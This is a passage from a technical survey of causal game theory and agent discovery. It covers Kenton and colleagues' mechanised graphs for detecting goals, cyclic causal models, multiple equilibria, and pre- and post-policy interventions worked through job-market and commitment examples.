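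Real experiments often can't satisfy the fifth assumption. If the experimenter can only move q between 0.6 and 0.9, a mouse with p = 0.75 always goes right, and the test doesn't detect that it cares about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions that are enough to find a decision, though the procedure may then label other variables as decisions too. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The available interventions must also change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states that the method works for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions, a qualification missing from the original abstract.

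The procedure can still succeed when an assumption fails. The warmth-loving mouse violates the first assumption, because the only path from its choice to the cheese runs through its position, which is now also a utility. At p = 0.75, going right beats going left by 0.65 when q is 0.9 and loses by 0.15 when q is 0.1. The mouse therefore still responds to the cheese odds, and the procedure correctly labels both position and cheese as utilities.

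### Translating between the two graphs

Someone who already has a game graph can build the mechanised graph without experiments. Kenton and colleagues' reverse procedure gives every variable a mechanism and draws M_V → M_D whenever V is s-reachable from D. It marks the edge as terminal if V is a utility of the agent making decision D and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities. (Their pseudocode leaves out the requirement that V be a utility, but their explanation and proofs include it. Without it, the procedure would mark the edge from the mouse's position as terminal.)

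Theorem 2 shows that converting a game graph that satisfies the assumptions to a mechanised graph and back gives the original graph. The example of the warmth-loving mouse shows what can go wrong when the first assumption fails. The reverse procedure marks the edge from position as terminal but not the edge from the cheese, because the path to the cheese runs through position. Converting back to a game graph then turns the cheese into a chance variable, so the model no longer shows that the mouse wants it.

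When we start from a mechanised graph, Theorem 3 applies only if the graph comes from a game that satisfies the five assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge also has an incoming terminal edge. The lamp violates the second condition. The game graph represents it as a chance variable, so converting back gives its mechanism no incoming edges and removes the link from the cheese odds to the lamp. A game graph cannot show that the mechanism of a chance or utility variable depends on something else. This can matter in practice, for example when a recommender system's utility comes from a model trained on its users' behaviour.

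### Two agents with the same goal

Kenton and colleagues describe two cases that break the first assumption and lead to a wrong game graph. One is the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences only the human knows. The human and the robot each make two decisions, the robot sees what the human does, and both receive the same utility. The mechanised graph is correct, but the utility's mechanism has terminal edges to all four decision rules, so the procedure assigns all four decisions to one agent.

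This mistake can change what the model predicts. In an invented example, a person wants tea on 60% of days and coffee on the rest. The person points left or right, and a robot that sees only the gesture brings one of the drinks. Both get 1 if the drink is right and 0 otherwise. If pointing left means tea and pointing right means coffee, the robot always brings the right drink. But they might settle on the person always pointing left and the robot always bringing tea. Each then gets 0.6 on average, and neither can do better by changing only their own rule. A single agent choosing both rules together would pick the first arrangement and get 1.

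Kenton and colleagues suggest separating such agents with a condition called sufficient recall, which holds if the mechanism edges among each agent's own decision rules form no cycle. In the drinks example, the robot's rule depends on what the person's gestures mean, and the person's rule depends on how the robot responds to them. This forms a cycle, which suggests that the two rules belong to different agents. But if the robot could see which drink the person wanted, its best rule would no longer depend on the gestures, so the cycle would disappear and the two would still look like one agent. The condition could also split a single agent that forgets what it knew earlier.

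A group may also behave like a single agent even though its members want different things. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent if a simpler model, with the group as the decision-maker, makes the same predictions as the detailed model under the interventions of interest. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who had different preferences and voted on how much their country would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. Their baseline for comparison was a prediction that the levels would stay the same.

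The results depended on how each country made its decisions. Under median voting, treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6%. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, it reduced the error by 95.0%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it raised the error 9.3% above the baseline. So whether it makes sense to treat several people as one agent can depend on how they make decisions together, which a shared utility doesn't describe.

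### A goal that the action does not affect

In the other case, an agent's action has no effect on its own utility. Suppose a woman leaves food on the left or right side of her garden each night (A). A fox chooses a side without knowing where the food is that night (B). The fox wants to find the food (U_B), and the woman wants to see the fox, which she can do only if it goes left (U_A). The object-level graph is A → U_B ← B → U_A.

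No directed path runs from A to U_A. With the fox's rule fixed, every rule for placing the food gives the woman the same expected utility, so her rule doesn't respond to changes elsewhere in the model. The procedure therefore identifies the fox as an agent but labels the woman's choice and her utility as chance variables. But her rule does affect her utility, along the path M_A → M_B → B → U_A. If she puts the food on the left on 90% of nights, a fox that learns the odds will always go left, and she will see it every night.

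Under Kenton and colleagues' assumptions, agents take the other rules as given and never use such a path. Real people do use such paths, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which artificial agents would learn to. Relaxing those assumptions would not be enough to detect the woman's goal, because a leave-one-out test for M_UA → M_A fixes every other mechanism, including the fox's rule, and a woman who knows that the fox won't adapt has no reason to train it. Her behaviour depends on how the fox's rule would respond to hers, but the value of M_B is only the fox's current rule. Detecting her goal would require an experiment in which the fox can adapt.

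### How many experiments it takes

With n object-level variables there are 2n variables in total, so there are 2n(2n − 1) ordered pairs to test, or 30 in the mouse example. Each pair may need testing under many settings of the other variables, because a single difference confirms an edge but ruling one out requires trying every setting.

Suppose the experimenter uses only deterministic mechanisms. In the mouse example, D, X, U and M_D have two possible values each, while M_X and M_U have four each, giving 256 combinations. Each experiment leaves one variable free and sets the others. Covering every setting takes 128 experiments for each of the four variables with two values and 64 for each of the two with four values, or 640 in total. For a chain of six binary variables instead of three, the total is 622,592.

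Most of these experiments are unnecessary if we assume that nothing in a single round affects a mechanism. Finding the mechanism edges then takes 32 experiments for the mouse and 3,584 for the longer chain. The 16 in which the mouse's rule is free are the cells of the table above, so checking for terminal edges requires no extra experiments. But a single experiment can take a lot of work, because the agent has to settle on a rule under the new conditions, and a reinforcement-learning program may have to be trained again. Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery algorithms exist, but they usually require further assumptions. Using fewer variables also reduces the work, but it can change which of them look like decisions.

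### Later work on measuring goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe the discovery procedure as theoretical rather than practical. They also object that the same system can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. The repeated-play reading partly addresses this objection by giving a reason to treat some variables as mechanisms. The measure MacDermott and colleagues propose does not require labelling variables as mechanisms, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

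The measure depends on how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, a mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the average log probability of its choices is −0.50 under the best goal-based prediction and −0.69 under the random one. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a program in a small simulated world with a cliff. The program's score for pursuing the world's reward fell from 2.4 when it moved at random 10% of the time to 0.008 when it did so 90% of the time.

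This measure can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an intermediate variable d-separates a decision from a later variable, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the later one. The mouse on the ice always goes right, which is the best choice both for getting cheese and for ending up on the right. It therefore scores 0.69 for both goals, although only the edge from the cheese is terminal. The terminal-edge test distinguishes them by changing the environment and giving the mouse time to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might help separate true goals from spurious ones.

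The online post *unsupervised agent discovery* describes a working program that looks for agents in recorded data without interventions. It groups variables that carry information about one another, then checks whether each group is nearly independent of its surroundings apart from its inputs and outputs. In simulations, the program merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also merges separate agents that behave identically, such as solar panels that respond to sunlight in the same way. It merges them because they are statistically dependent, not because they share a utility.

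Work on language models has addressed related questions but has not run the terminal-edge test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in causal terms and uses the definition to assess reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The definition assumes that a system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, which the paper acknowledges may not be true of language models.

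An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the goal check. A language-model agent moved around a grid in which it sometimes needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it reliably solved these tasks. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. An agent that valued the key only for opening the door, and responded optimally to the change, would have ignored the key. But this doesn't show that the model wanted keys for their own sake. It may have learned from other games or stories that keys are usually worth collecting, and failed to adapt when this one was useless. The terminal-edge test assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, so someone using it could mistake such a habit for a goal.

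## Handling cycles among decision rules

The tests for terminal edges fix every mechanism except one, so the modeller never has to solve for two decision rules that depend on each other. But to predict what the agents will do, the modeller has to leave all their rules free at once. In the job-market game, the worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and vice versa, so neither can be worked out first.

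### A condition on the rules, not a loop in time

Matching pennies is a simple game with this kind of cycle. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

If two players make choices D_1 and D_2 and receive payoffs U_1 and U_2, the object-level graph has an edge from each choice to each payoff, and no cycle. Because how each player should play depends on how the other plays, the mechanised graph also has the edges M_D1 → M_D2 and M_D2 → M_D1, which form a cycle.

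These two edges mean that a pair of rules is a rational outcome only if each rule is a best response to the other. This condition works like a pair of simultaneous equations, which may or may not have a solution and don't require either variable to come first. The players don't react to each other during a round, since neither can see the other's coin. The object-level graph is therefore acyclic, and once we have a pair of rules, the usual product formula gives the probability of every outcome. The cycle affects only which pairs of rules are possible.

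A process that unfolds over time needs separate nodes for each round, as in the bandit problem, and its arrows form no cycle. Suppose each player always plays the best response to the other's last move. If both start with heads, the second player switches to tails, the first follows, the second switches back to heads, and the first follows again, which returns them to where they started. A solution of the cyclic graph is a pair of rules that such a process would leave unchanged. The graph doesn't show whether the process ever reaches a solution, and in this example it never does.

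### No solution, one or several

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give a general definition. Write E for the noise terms, X for all the other variables and f for the structural equations taken together. A solution is a pair of random variables (X, E) such that E has the distribution given in the model and

X = f(X, E) with probability 1

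An acyclic model always has a solution and gives X only one distribution, because we can fix the noise and calculate the other variables in order. A cyclic model may have no solution, or several solutions with different distributions.

Matching pennies has no solution if the players can use only deterministic rules. The first player's equation sets M_D1 equal to M_D2, the second player's sets M_D2 to the opposite of M_D1, and no pair of rules satisfies both. If the second player also wanted to match, both equations would be M_D1 = M_D2, and "both heads" and "both tails" would be solutions. Any random choice between those two pairs would also be a solution, because the equations hold whichever pair is chosen.

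Changing what the second player wants is an intervention on M_U2, so an intervention can remove every solution from a model that had some. An intervention can also create a solution in a model that had none. In matching pennies, if the first player's rule is fixed at heads, the only solution is for the second player to choose tails. For this reason, Bongers and colleagues define a model without reference to its solutions, so that an intervention always produces a well-defined model, even if that model has no solution.

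Matching pennies has exactly one solution when decision rules can be random. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins with probability y by choosing heads and 1 − y by choosing tails. If y were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads and the second would always respond with tails, so y would be 0, contradicting the assumption. If y were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make y equal 1, again a contradiction. So y must be 1/2, and x must be 1/2 too, because otherwise the second player would not be willing to randomise.

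Other games have several solutions even with random rules. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Now let x and y be the probabilities of choosing A. The first player expects 2y from A and 1 − y from B, and is indifferent when y = 1/3. The second expects x from A and 2(1 − x) from B, and is indifferent when x = 2/3. This coordination game has three equilibria:

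| x | y | Probability that both choose A | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/3 and 2/3 |

In the third equilibrium, the players choose differently with probability 5/9, and both do worse than in either of the other two, but neither can do better by changing only their own rule. The payoffs and the assumption of best response therefore allow three different values for the probability that both players choose A.

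### Assuming that there is only one solution

Kenton and colleagues allow cycles among mechanisms but assume that the model has exactly one solution, with or without interventions, so every question about an intervention has a single answer. Uniqueness also helps simplify a model. Bongers and colleagues show that a modeller can remove a group of variables and treat it as a black box if it has exactly one output for each input. The two rules in the coordination game don't meet this condition, because the same payoffs are compatible with three pairs of rules.

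The coordination game therefore violates the assumption. Kenton and colleagues' fixed order for breaking ties doesn't solve the problem, because neither solution involves a tie. Whether both players always choose A or both always choose B, each strictly prefers to match the other, so both solutions remain under any order.

Tie-breaking causes a different problem in matching pennies, where both players are indifferent in the only equilibrium. That equilibrium satisfies the players' equations only if each player's tie-breaking order ranks "heads with probability 1/2" first. Even with that order, a change in the payoffs can leave the equations without a solution. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and suppose the first player now gets 2 for matching on heads and still 1 for matching on tails. Heads is worth 2y to the first player and tails 1 − y,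 so the first player is indifferent only if y = 1/3. The second player still picks 1/2 when indifferent, so no pair of rules satisfies both equations, although the game has an equilibrium at x = 1/2 and y = 1/3.

The assumption matters much less in Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure. To test for an edge into M_D2, the experimenter sets M_D1, which cuts the cycle. In the coordination game, the second player responds to "always A" with A and to "always B" with B, so the experimenter finds the edge without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach if left alone. Problems arise if someone later uses the finished graph to predict what happens when both rules are free.

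If the modeller knows what leads the players to one equilibrium, such as an announcement before the game or a habit from an earlier one, adding it to the model can restore uniqueness. The modeller can't get this information from the payoffs alone.

### Keeping every equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues don't assume a unique solution. Their rationality relations let an indifferent player use any of the tied rules, so the equilibrium of matching pennies survives every change in the payoffs described above. The answer to a question is then the set of distinct values across the equilibria. For the probability that both players choose A, this set is {0, 2/9, 1}.

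They work through the job-market game on the assumption that half the workers are hard-working, and find three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree; graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half the hard workers and no lazy ones | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates; others with probability 0.6 or less | 3.5 |

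The first and last rows each contain infinitely many policy profiles, because the firm's rule for an applicant who never turns up can vary. This variation doesn't affect the worker's expected utility, so the answer is {3.5, 4, 5}. If we observe that the worker went to university, the first row drops out and the answer becomes {3.5, 4}.

An observation can also be informative because it is evidence about which equilibrium we are in. Within any one equilibrium, once we know a worker's education, we learn nothing more from the firm's decision about whether the worker is hard-working, because the firm sees only education. If we don't know the equilibrium, the decision can be informative. A worker without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/2 in the first row and 1/3 in the second. If the firm rejects this worker, we can rule out the first row, so the probability is 1/3. Using d-separation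 on the object-level graph therefore requires holding the mechanisms fixed.

A set can be awkward to use, so Hammond and colleagues also allow bounds and statements about all or some of the equilibria. Bounds can discard a lot of information. In the coordination game, the bounds on the probability that both players choose A are 0 and 1, which hold for any probability, whereas the set excludes 1/2. A statement about every equilibrium can be more useful, such as that each player's expected payoff is at least 2/3 in all three. But such statements are automatically true if there are no equilibria. Matching pennies has none when the rules are deterministic, so "the first player wins in every equilibrium" and "the second player wins in every equilibrium" are both true. We should therefore check that the set isn't empty before relying on such a statement.

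Another weakness is that the set does not reflect how well each equilibrium explains the evidence. If both players choose A in one round, that rules out the equilibrium in which both always choose B, but not the one with random rules. The random equilibrium would remain in the set even after a hundred such rounds, although it makes that run of results extremely unlikely. Hammond and colleagues mention putting a probability distribution over policies, which deals with this problem. With equal weights on the three equilibria, the probability that both choose A is 0.41 at first and rises to 0.86 after one round in which they do. But the modeller needs a reason for the weights, and neither the payoffs nor the rationality relations provide one.

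### Separating responses from settings

White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, avoid the cycle by giving each variable two roles, a response and a setting. The response is the value that the variable's structural equation produces, and the setting is the value that somebody gives the variable from outside. According to Kenton and colleagues, White and Chalak object to cyclic models without a unique solution because such models leave it unclear how a variable would respond to an intervention, so causal claims have no definite meaning.

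In the coordination game, this gives each player's rule a response r and a setting s:

r_1 = best response to s_2

r_2 = best response to s_1

All the arrows run from settings to responses, so there is no cycle. If somebody sets the first player's rule to "always A" and the second's to "always B", the responses are "always B" for the first player and "always A" for the second. A player's response can differ from their own setting because it is what they would choose when facing the other player's setting. With a rule for breaking ties, every combination of settings has exactly one set of responses.

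An equilibrium is a pair of settings that equal their own responses, and the coordination game still has three of them. The model needs a procedure for reaching one of them to predict what the players do when nobody sets their rules. If the players take turns responding to each other and both start from A, they stay there, and the probability that both choose A is 1. If both start from B, that probability is 0. Hammond and colleagues describe settable systems as explicitly including details such as the algorithm an agent uses to choose or the procedure that selects an equilibrium.

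That works for two programs whose learning algorithms the modeller can read. With people, the modeller usually has to guess the procedure, and a single number based on that guess can look better supported than it is. Reporting the set {0, 2/9, 1} is then more honest, though the set may be too wide to guide a decision.

### When an agent forgets its own choices

Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on what an agent remembers. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if players can use mixed policies, which draw a complete plan at random before play begins. The policies in a causal game are behavioural, meaning the agent randomises separately at each decision. The two kinds of policy are equivalent for an agent with one decision, but when an agent has several, a mixed policy can coordinate choices that a behavioural policy has to leave independent.

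Two conditions describe how much an agent remembers:

- **Perfect recall:** the agent's decisions have an order in which, at each one, it observes all its earlier choices and everything it observed when making them.
- **Sufficient recall:** as before, there is no cycle among the agent's own decision rules, here using the edges that s-reachability finds.

An agent with perfect recall can reproduce the results of any mixed policy with a behavioural one. It also always has sufficient recall, but an agent can have sufficient recall without perfect recall. Suppose an agent sees how a coin lands and chooses left or right. When it then chooses up or down, it sees its first choice but has forgotten how the coin landed. If its payoff depends only on the two choices, the rule for the second choice doesn't depend on the rule for the first, so the agent has sufficient recall.

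Hammond and colleagues use a game of this shape to show what such an agent can't do. One policy uses each of two plans half the time. The first plan is to go left on heads and right on tails, then choose up after left and down after right. The second is to go left and then down whatever the coin shows. Under this policy, after going left, the agent chooses up half the time if the coin landed heads and never if it landed tails. No behavioural policy can match this, because the rule for the second choice depends only on the first choice, which is "left" in both cases.

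If every agent has sufficient recall, the game still has at least one Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, a result that goes back to Koller and Milch. The condition forbids cycles among one agent's own rules but permits cycles between different agents' rules. Matching pennies satisfies it because each player has only one rule. The coordination game also satisfies it but has more than one equilibrium, so sufficient recall doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium.

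The guarantee fails without sufficient recall. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which one player makes two choices without observing the first when making the second. A variant of matching pennies has the same best responses as their example. The first player puts down two coins and the second player puts down one. If the first player's coins differ, the first player loses 2. If they agree, the first player wins 1 if they match the second player's coin and loses 1 if they don't. The game is zero-sum. The best rule for each of the first player's coins depends on the rule for the other, so the first player's two rules form a cycle.

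To see that there is no equilibrium in behavioural policies, suppose first that the second player always chooses the same side. The first player matches it with both coins, and the second player then wants to switch. So the second player must randomise, and will do so only if two heads and two tails are equally likely. If the first player's coins are heads with probabilities x_1 and x_2, this means

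x_1 × x_2 = (1 − x_1) × (1 − x_2), or x_1 + x_2 = 1

The two coins then differ with probability x_1² + (1 − x_1)², which is at least 1/2. When they agree, the first player wins half the time, so the average payoff from those rounds is 0. The first player's expected payoff is therefore at most −1. But always putting down two heads or always two tails, depending on which side the second player favours, would give at least 0. The first player would change policy, so this isn't an equilibrium either.

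A mixed policy solves the problem. The first player tosses a coin before the game to decide between two heads and two tails, the second player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and neither can do better by changing policy. If the first player could see the first coin when placing the second, a behavioural policy that places the first coin at random and then copies it would also work. So would adding a private coin toss to the graph as a parent of both of the first player's choices. The first player's decision rules would still depend on each other, so sufficient recall would fail, but the game would have an equilibrium.

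Without the private coin toss, the mechanised graph still has a solution, but, as with the agent that chose between A and B twice, it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each of the three coins lands heads with probability 1/2. Changing the rule for just one of the first player's coins leaves the expected payoff at −1, and the second player is indifferent, so every rationality relation holds.

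## Asking what happens when a rule or an environment is changed

A modeller who knows a game's equilibria can ask what would happen if somebody changed part of the game. In the job-market example, a government might send a worker to university or assign university places by lottery. The effect on the worker depends on whether the firm learns of the change in time to adjust its hiring rule.

### Two kinds of causal game

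Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Predictions use one variable as evidence about another and need only probabilities. Interventions also need arrows that represent causal effects. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what actually happened, and they need structural equations.

Hammond and colleagues define one kind of game for each of the upper two levels. A causal game must become a causal model that satisfies autonomy whichever decision rules the agents adopt, because the modeller draws the graph before knowing what those rules will be.

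A structural causal game becomes a structural causal model once the agents' rules are written as structural equations. Each variable has its own independent noise term. Building such a game requires more knowledge of the functions, so the simpler causal game is better for anyone who doesn't need counterfactuals.

### Before or after the agents choose

Agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their decision rules, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention is made after they choose, or without their knowledge. The modeller works out a pre-policy effect by changing the game and then solving it, and a post-policy effect by solving the original game and then changing it while keeping the rules that the agents chose.

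In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable, and its effects can spread along mechanism edges to the decision rules. A post-policy intervention sets an object-level variable and leaves the rules unchanged, because no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. In the example of the mouse on the ice, moving most of the cheese to the left gives 0.70 as a pre-policy intervention and 0.30 as a post-policy one. Jørgensen and colleagues also asked a pre-policy question in their 2026 simulations of voting on pollution.

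Whether a change is pre-policy or post-policy depends on what the agents know when they choose, although the names suggest a difference in timing. A change made years ago is still post-policy if the agents choose without knowing about it.

The distinction can matter even with a single agent that has sufficient recall. The mouse has sufficient recall because it makes only one decision, yet the two answers for the mouse differ by 0.40. Hammond and colleagues remark that the distinction hardly matters for such an agent. This is true when the change is to the only decision in a game, because no other decision rule can change in response.

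Each kind of question has its own procedure, and the answer is a set because the payoffs may allow several equilibria:

- For a prediction, solve the game, discard the equilibria that the observation rules out, and compute the conditional probability in each one that remains. The observation can be an action or a whole decision rule.
- For an intervention, change the game before or after solving it, and compute the outcome in each equilibrium.
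- For a counterfactual, first use the observation to discard equilibria and update the noise terms. Then make the change, solving the game again if the agents can adapt, and compute the outcome with the updated noise.

### Sending workers to university

If half the workers are hard-working and both sides play best responses, the game has the three kinds of equilibrium found earlier. Let r be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and s the probability that it hires a non-graduate.

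| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | r | s | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None go | Nobody | 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Some go | Half the hard workers | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All go | Everybody | 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 3.5 |

As before, if we see a worker at university, the worker's expected utility could be either 3.5 or 4. Once we know that the worker's rule is "always go", only 3.5 is possible. Knowing the rule tells us more than seeing a single action, because several rules can produce the same action.

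Now suppose the government sends a worker to university without telling the firm. It ignores the worker's type, so the degree costs the worker 1.5 on average. A job is worth 5, and the worker gets one with probability r. The expected utility is

5r − 3/2

In the some-go and all-go equilibria, r is 1 and the worker gets 3.5. In the none-go equilibria, r can be anything, because the firm never meets a graduate. The full answer is therefore every value from −1.5 to 3.5.

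In the authors' version of their published article, Hammond and colleagues list only the two endpoints for the worker's payoff, {−3/2, 7/2}, and Fox (2024) repeats them in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*. The worker gets −3/2 if the firm rejects every graduate and 7/2 if it hires every graduate. A firm that would hire half of them is also playing a best response, and the worker then gets 1.

If the firm knows that everybody has to go, the low values disappear. Half of all graduates are hard-working, so hiring one gives the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one gives −0.5. The firm therefore hires them all, and the worker gets 3.5.

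A lottery for university places gives a different result again. Suppose the government announces that it will send half the workers, chosen at random. Education then says nothing about type, so graduates and non-graduates are each half hard-working, and the firm does best to hire everybody. The worker always gets the job and pays for a degree half the time:

5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25

This matches the printed answer of 17/4. If the government ran the same lottery in secret, the firm would keep its old rule, and the worker could get anything from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on the equilibrium.

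Imposing a rule is also different from observing it. No equilibrium has workers going to university at random regardless of type, so treating this lottery rule as an observation rules out every equilibrium and leaves an empty set. Treating it as an intervention gives 4.25, because the worker's rule no longer has to be a best response.

The government could also change the environment. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, imagine moving the game to a town where everybody is hard-working, and ask whether this raises the chance of getting a job. It can't do so in the none-go and all-go equilibria, where every worker already gets one. In the some-go equilibrium, a quarter of workers are graduates and all of them get jobs, while 80% of the rest do, so the overall chance is 0.85. (The paper gives 9/10, which is the chance for a hard worker.)

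If every worker became hard-working and both sides kept their some-go rules, half the workers would go to university and a worker's chance of getting a job would be 0.9. If both sides instead knew about the change, the chance would be 1 in every equilibrium, because the firm would no longer have a reason to reject any worker it expects to meet.

### What would have happened to this worker

Suppose we meet a worker who didn't go to university and ask how they would have fared if they had gone and the firm's rule had stayed the same. Their not going rules out the all-go equilibria. As we saw earlier, a worker without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/2 in a none-go equilibrium and 1/3 in the some-go equilibrium.

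We then send this worker to university and keep the firm's rule. In the none-go equilibria, the expected utility is again 5r − 3/2. In the some-go equilibrium, the firm hires every graduate, and the average cost of a degree for this worker is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, so the result is

5 − 5/3 = 10/3

The answer is again the whole range from −1.5 to 3.5, which includes 10/3. Hammond and colleagues give a single value, 7/2, which is correct only for a none-go equilibrium in which the firm would hire every graduate.

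The range shrinks if the firm can adapt. Suppose university had been compulsory and the firm had known this. The firm would have hired all graduates, so the same worker would have got 3.5 if the actual equilibrium was none-go and 10/3 if it was some-go. The evidence about the worker's type still applies even though the firm's rule changes.

Counterfactuals also depend on how an agent randomises, even when its decision rule stays the same. Suppose a firm hires half of all graduates and half of everyone else, and it has just rejected a non-graduate. If it tosses one coin per applicant and hires on heads, it would also have rejected that person with a degree. If it hires graduates on heads and others on tails, it would have hired that person with a degree. If it uses one coin for graduates and a separate one for everyone else, the chance that it would have done so is one half.

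Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins, meaning that each decision has an independent random draw for every combination of decision rule and observation. They choose this because agents with behavioural policies randomise afresh in each situation, but they acknowledge that infinitely many other functions would produce the same rule. The assumption doesn't affect the answer for the worker who stayed away, because we learned nothing about the firm's coins.

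When the agents can adapt, the modeller also has to decide which rules carry over from the actual world. Suppose two players in a coordination game each choose A or B, we know that both always choose A, and a spectator has bet on the result. If the bet had been larger, the players would presumably still have chosen A, because the size of the bet doesn't matter to them.

By default, Hammond and colleagues use what they call the simplicity principle, which gives a different answer. The modeller works out every rule again after a pre-policy change, so the old equilibrium has no bearing on the new one, and the probability that both players choose A can again be 0, 2/9 or 1. Under their alternative, the closest possible world principle, the modeller keeps as much information about the actual rules as possible, which gives the expected answer of 1.

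They prefer the simplicity principle because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on cyclic models, though they recognise that it can discard evidence. They put an algorithm for the alternative in an appendix. Both principles give the same answers to their job-market questions. For example, if a worker's rule had been "always go" instead of "never go", the firm would have responded by hiring graduates, and the worker would have got 3.5.

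### When only some agents know

Fox points out that the effect of a disruption at one firm in a supply chain depends on how the other firms adapt and whether they know about it. Often only some of them know. In the job market, the firm might not know that the worker has another offer, and the worker might not know that the firm has a new hiring quota.

Mishra and colleagues extend the method to such cases. They build every change from four operations: setting the distribution of an object-level variable, setting a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one. They prove that these operations are enough to produce any intervention, and that the modeller can always put them in a single list so that each agent sees the game as it stands at some point along the list. The list may have to include a step that undoes an earlier operation before the next agent sees the game.

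The modeller then works through the list. When it reaches the point at which an agent sees the game, the modeller solves the game in its current state, fixes that agent's rule and continues. (The printed algorithm fixes the rules before applying the operations that the agents are supposed to see, but the paper's examples follow the order given here.)

One of their examples is about commitment. A leader chooses Top or Bottom and a follower chooses Left or Right, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

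| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top gives the leader 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to Top is Left, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left, and the leader gets 2.

The leader gains from giving up the better action and committing to Bottom only because the follower finds out. When the follower knows about the commitment, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. If the commitment is secret, the follower still chooses Left. Mishra and colleagues say that the leader then gets 2, but the payoff in their own table is 1.

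The leader does even better by committing to a random choice. If the leader promises to choose Top with probability p, the follower gets p from Left and 2(1 − p) from Right, and so prefers Right when p is below 2/3. The leader then gets 3 + p, which is 3.5 at p = 1/2. The paper gives p = 2/3 as the best commitment, with a payoff of 11/3. But at exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets only 5/3 if the follower picks Left. A leader who can't rely on an indifferent follower to pick Right should set p slightly below 2/3.

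The cost of secrecy can be much greater. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a guide for practitioners, use a game of deterrence. A defender decides whether it would really retaliate, and an adversary decides whether to attack:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Would retaliate | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the defender would retaliate and the adversary doesn't attack. In another, the defender is bluffing and the adversary attacks. In a third, the defender would retaliate with probability 1/1000 and the adversary attacks with probability 1/1000. If the defender publicly commits to retaliating, the adversary doesn't attack and the defender's payoff is 1. If the defender commits in secret, its payoff is 1, −0.001 or −1000, depending on the equilibrium. It gets −1000 if the adversary was already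 expecting a bluff.

Taking information away can also help. In the job market example, Mishra and colleagues consider hiding education from the firm, which removes the arrow from the worker's decision to the firm's. This also removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule, because the firm can no longer use education to judge type. When half the workers are hard-working, the firm hires everybody. If workers know this, none of them goes to university and each gets 5, more than the 4.25 from the public lottery.

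The method is weak at handling what agents believe about one another. In Mishra and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Somebody tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, alongside mutual defection. Mishra and colleagues suppose that she cooperates half the time while Bob defects. The pair's expected total payoff then falls from −4 to −4.5, so the offer leaves them worse off.

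For this to happen, Alice must assume that Bob has heard the same news. If she knew that he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would defect too, leaving the total at −4. The paper treats two ways of ordering the operations as equivalent, but in one of them Bob's rule is already fixed at "defect" when Alice chooses, and her best response to that rule is to defect. The order of the operations therefore affects what agents assume about one another as well as which changes they see, and the modeller has to check that both are right.

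### Changing rules without solving the game

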